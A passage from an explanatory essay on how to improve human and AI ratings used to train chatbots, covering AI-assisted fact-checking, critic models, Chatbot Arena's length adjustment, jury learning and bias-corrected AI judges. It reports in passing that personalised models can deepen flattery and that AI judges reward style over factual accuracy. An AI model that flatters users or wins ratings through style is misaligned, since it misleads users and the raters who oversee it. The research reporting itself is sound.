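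The researchers then gave different groups of raters different kinds of help with these difficult sentences. Without help, individual raters were right 69.3% of the time. The only help that clearly improved on this was showing raters the AI's search results and the passages it had quoted as evidence, without its reasoning or verdict. Those raters were right 73.3% of the time. They did better on sentences the AI had judged correctly (79.3%, up from 71.3%) and no worse on the others.

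When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were right on about 86% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, but did significantly worse than unaided raters on those it had judged incorrectly. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Quoted evidence probably works better because raters still have to reach a conclusion themselves. With several raters per sentence and a majority vote, quoted evidence raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%.

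The benefit disappeared in a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice and unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time on the whole set. Evidence no longer helped them with the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Raters may also have been taking more time. They judged about 25 sentences an hour in the first round and averaged 13 in the last, though the later figure includes groups with help. Practice and time together improved individual accuracy more than any form of AI help did, but at that later rate, a rater would need about three hours to check a page of 40 claims.

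An AI can also act as a critic that points out possible flaws. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with summaries in 2022, and McAleese and colleagues followed in 2024 with a model called CriticGPT. Jain and colleagues call the later results mixed: CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. A critic that misses fewer flaws also tends to invent more of them.

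More recent results on other tasks are similar. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared more than 420 lay participants with GPT-5-mini on questions that tested knowledge, fact-checking, reading of long texts and detection of deception. The AI was right on 68.9% of questions, and the participants' majority answer was right on 49.9%. Letting people decide the questions the AI was unsure about raised accuracy only to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

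On the questions where the AI was least confident, the researchers showed participants its two most likely answers with short explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's suggestions were right, but by only 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, where they were wrong. So the participants mostly learned to accept good suggestions, which is of little use to a developer who needs people to catch the AI's mistakes.

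Shared help can also make raters' judgements less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four reviewers read the same AI critique of a research paper, then scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers, without the critique, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial is too small to establish a pattern, but a developer who saw the first set of scores might mistake the influence of a single critique for independent agreement among four reviewers.

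### Removing the effect of style

If raters favour long, well-formatted answers, a developer can try to subtract that preference after collecting the votes. Chatbot Arena began doing this in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how they added style to the Bradley-Terry formula. With length as the only style term, it becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sA − sB + c × z))

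where sA and sB are the two models' scores, z is the difference between the answers' lengths divided by their combined length, and c measures how much length affects votes. A 40-token answer against a 20-token one gives a z of 0.33, while 520 tokens against 500 gives only 0.02. The researchers estimate the scores and c together from all the votes, then rank the models by their scores alone. The full version has similar terms for headings, lists and bold text.

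If c is 0.5, a 600-token answer has an advantage of 0.25 over a 200-token one (0.5 × 400/800), so it would win 56% of the time if the models were equally good. A model that wins 56% of such comparisons would therefore be rated no higher than its opponent. When Li and colleagues applied the method, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

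The method takes little extra work because it needs no new votes. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applied a similar adjustment to AI judges, which brought their rankings closer to Arena's and made it harder for a model to gain by being wordy. Chen, Chiang and colleagues explain in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that Arena's researchers have since extended the idea to emojis and emotional tone.

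The adjustment can overcorrect, though. Longer answers are sometimes better, for instance when they show the steps of a calculation, and the regression may attribute votes to length when voters actually liked the content. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and hope to run randomised trials. Showing voters the same content in a long and a short version would be a fairer test.

Style control also can't correct for factual errors that voters miss. Suppose two models write answers with the same length and formatting, but one gets a date wrong in every third answer. If voters don't notice, each model wins half the time, and the regression gives them equal scores. Adding a term for the number of errors wouldn't help. Someone would first have to find the errors, and the regression would then show, correctly, that they had no effect on the votes. The developer would have to decide how much an error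 should count without relying on the votes.

### Letting raters correct the inference

A preference label doesn't record the reason for a choice, so a reward model may learn the wrong one. Someone who chose a sad film over a comedy may have wanted the sadness, the director or the shorter running time. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a method for stating a model's inferences about such reasons in plain language, so that people can edit them.

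A language model reads many pairs of options and writes reasons for choosing each one. It then condenses these reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as emotional depth for films. The method finds how each dimension is represented in the options' embeddings and learns a person's preferences only along those dimensions. This rules out many explanations that fit a handful of choices only by chance.

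The researchers tested the method on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. Each person made 20 choices. After each choice, some people also saw three inferences about themselves, such as that they love highly emotional films, and could correct them. The named dimensions predicted people's other choices better than the same number of random dimensions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

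Corrections helped less consistently. Letting people reject an inference improved predictions by a further 4.5 points for dilemmas but made no clear difference for films. Letting them change its strength added 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. The benefit was largest after a few choices, so the method could be useful when each rater supplies little data.

In every version of the experiment, people preferred the profiles that included their corrections, even in the one where the corrections didn't improve predictions. A rater's approval is therefore weak evidence that a profile is accurate.

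No raters have yet tried the method on chatbot answers. The researchers analysed a set of these answers and found sensible dimensions such as conciseness, structure and emotional resonance, but these captured only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% for films. The method looks most promising for matters of taste, where raters can recognise and delete a wrong inference about themselves, such as "prefers long answers". It looks less promising for catching factual errors, because raters can't report a false claim that they overlooked.

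### Keeping each rater's labels

Merging raters' verdicts into one label saves storage and simplifies training, but no one can later tell who disagreed. In their position paper on disagreement, Xu and colleagues ask developers to release every rater's labels, as HelpSteer2's developers did after first releasing only average scores from five raters. They also recommend collecting scores and written comments alongside comparisons, and concede that all this requires more money and computing.

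If a developer keeps each rater's label, they can train a model on how many raters chose each label, which worked better than majority voting in Ali and colleagues' toxicity experiment. They can also change how much each group counts without collecting new ratings. In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, a model learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a new item. The developer then chooses which people or groups make up the jury, and in what proportion.

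In the rash example, the reassuring answer won because most of the raters were lay people. A jury of six lay raters and six doctors would give it only 45% support on average (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2), so the more thorough answer would usually win. With a jury, the developer has to state and defend the mix of raters, whereas in an ordinary dataset the mix depends on who was recruited and goes unstated.

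Coyne sees jury learning as an example of the authority role, but its jurors have weak authority because the developer picks them and they never see the new answers. The model predicts each juror's verdict from the labels that person gave on other items, so its predictions may be poor for people who gave few labels or belong to small groups.

A personalised model avoids the vote by learning what each user likes. It suits matters of taste, such as whether to answer in paragraphs or bullet points, because one user's choice needn't affect anyone else. But it needs enough data from each person, and it can make flattery worse, as user profiles did in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests. A developer could let users change a chatbot's tone and format while keeping the same standard of accuracy for everyone.

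### AI judges and public principles

AI judges that follow written principles address both the cost and the inconsistency of human labels. One model can apply the same principles to millions of answers without the fatigue that affects human raters. Coyne cites early studies in which models trained on AI labels did about as well on benchmarks as models trained on human labels, or better.

But AI judges have some of the faults they are supposed to correct. In Jha's tests, they leaned towards the crowd's verdicts. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, 2025) found that they gave style more weight than factuality and safety, and that their preferences didn't correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge or instruction-following. A specific rubric may reduce this problem, since it gives the judge something to check.

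A developer can also use a small set of human labels to correct a large set of AI labels. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) have an AI judge label some comparisons that people have already judged, then measure the difference and subtract it. Suppose the AI picks the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 comparisons. On 500 similar comparisons that people also judged, the AI picks the longer answer 72% of the time and people pick it 60% of the time. Subtracting that 12-point difference from 70% gives a corrected figure of 58%. Their method makes this kind of correction during training and also allows for differences between the two sets of answers. They report results close to those from training entirely on human labels.

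The correction assumes that the human labels are right. This is reasonable for matters of taste, where the developer wants to know what people prefer, but it could make ratings of factual accuracy worse. GPT-4 penalised factual errors far more than Wu and Aji's crowdworkers did, so correcting it towards their choices would have made it penalise errors less. The small set of human labels should come from people who had the time and knowledge to check the answers.

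The public can also help choose the written principles. In Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic tried in 2023, members of the public help choose the principles and a model applies them. Coyne describes the model as extending the public's judgement instead of the designers'. OpenAI's collective alignment survey in 2025 also asked the public how the company's models should behave. If the company decides afterwards which suggestions to adopt, such input shows what the public thinks but gives it no authority over the models' behaviour.

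Public input of this kind is best suited to contested values, because it asks the people affected by the result. It also needs far fewer people than rating every answer. But people agree on principles more easily than on cases. Most would accept that a chatbot should respect both privacy and free speech, and still disagree about whether it should help a tenant name a landlord online. If the principles don't settle such a case, the AI judge will decide it based on what it learned from its training text. A developer could reduce this reliance on the judge by asking the panel about difficult examples as well as principles.

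### Matching the change to the judgement

| What raters judge | Most promising changes | Main cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable facts | Time to look things up, quoted evidence, test questions with verified answers | Several minutes per claim | Errors that nobody thinks to check |
| Skilled quality | Specialists, and rubrics that specialists write | Around ten new criteria per question in HealthBench | Disagreement between specialists, and faults missing from the rubric |
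| Taste | Labels from intended users, individual labels, personal settings | Many labels from each person | Users may like answers that are bad for them |
| Contested values | A representative panel that judges principles and hard cases | Recruitment, and a promise to accept the result | Minorities who keep losing |

Even if the right people judge each quality of the tenant's letter, the developer still has to combine their scores. Suppose it adds up scores out of 10 for accuracy, argument and tone. A draft with the wrong deadline might get 0, 9 and 10, for a total of 19, and beat a correct draft that gets 10, 5 and 3, for a total of 18. Giving accuracy more weight would make this rarer. The developer could prevent it by rejecting every draft with a serious factual error before comparing the rest, provided the fact-checkers are reliable enough not to reject good drafts by mistake.
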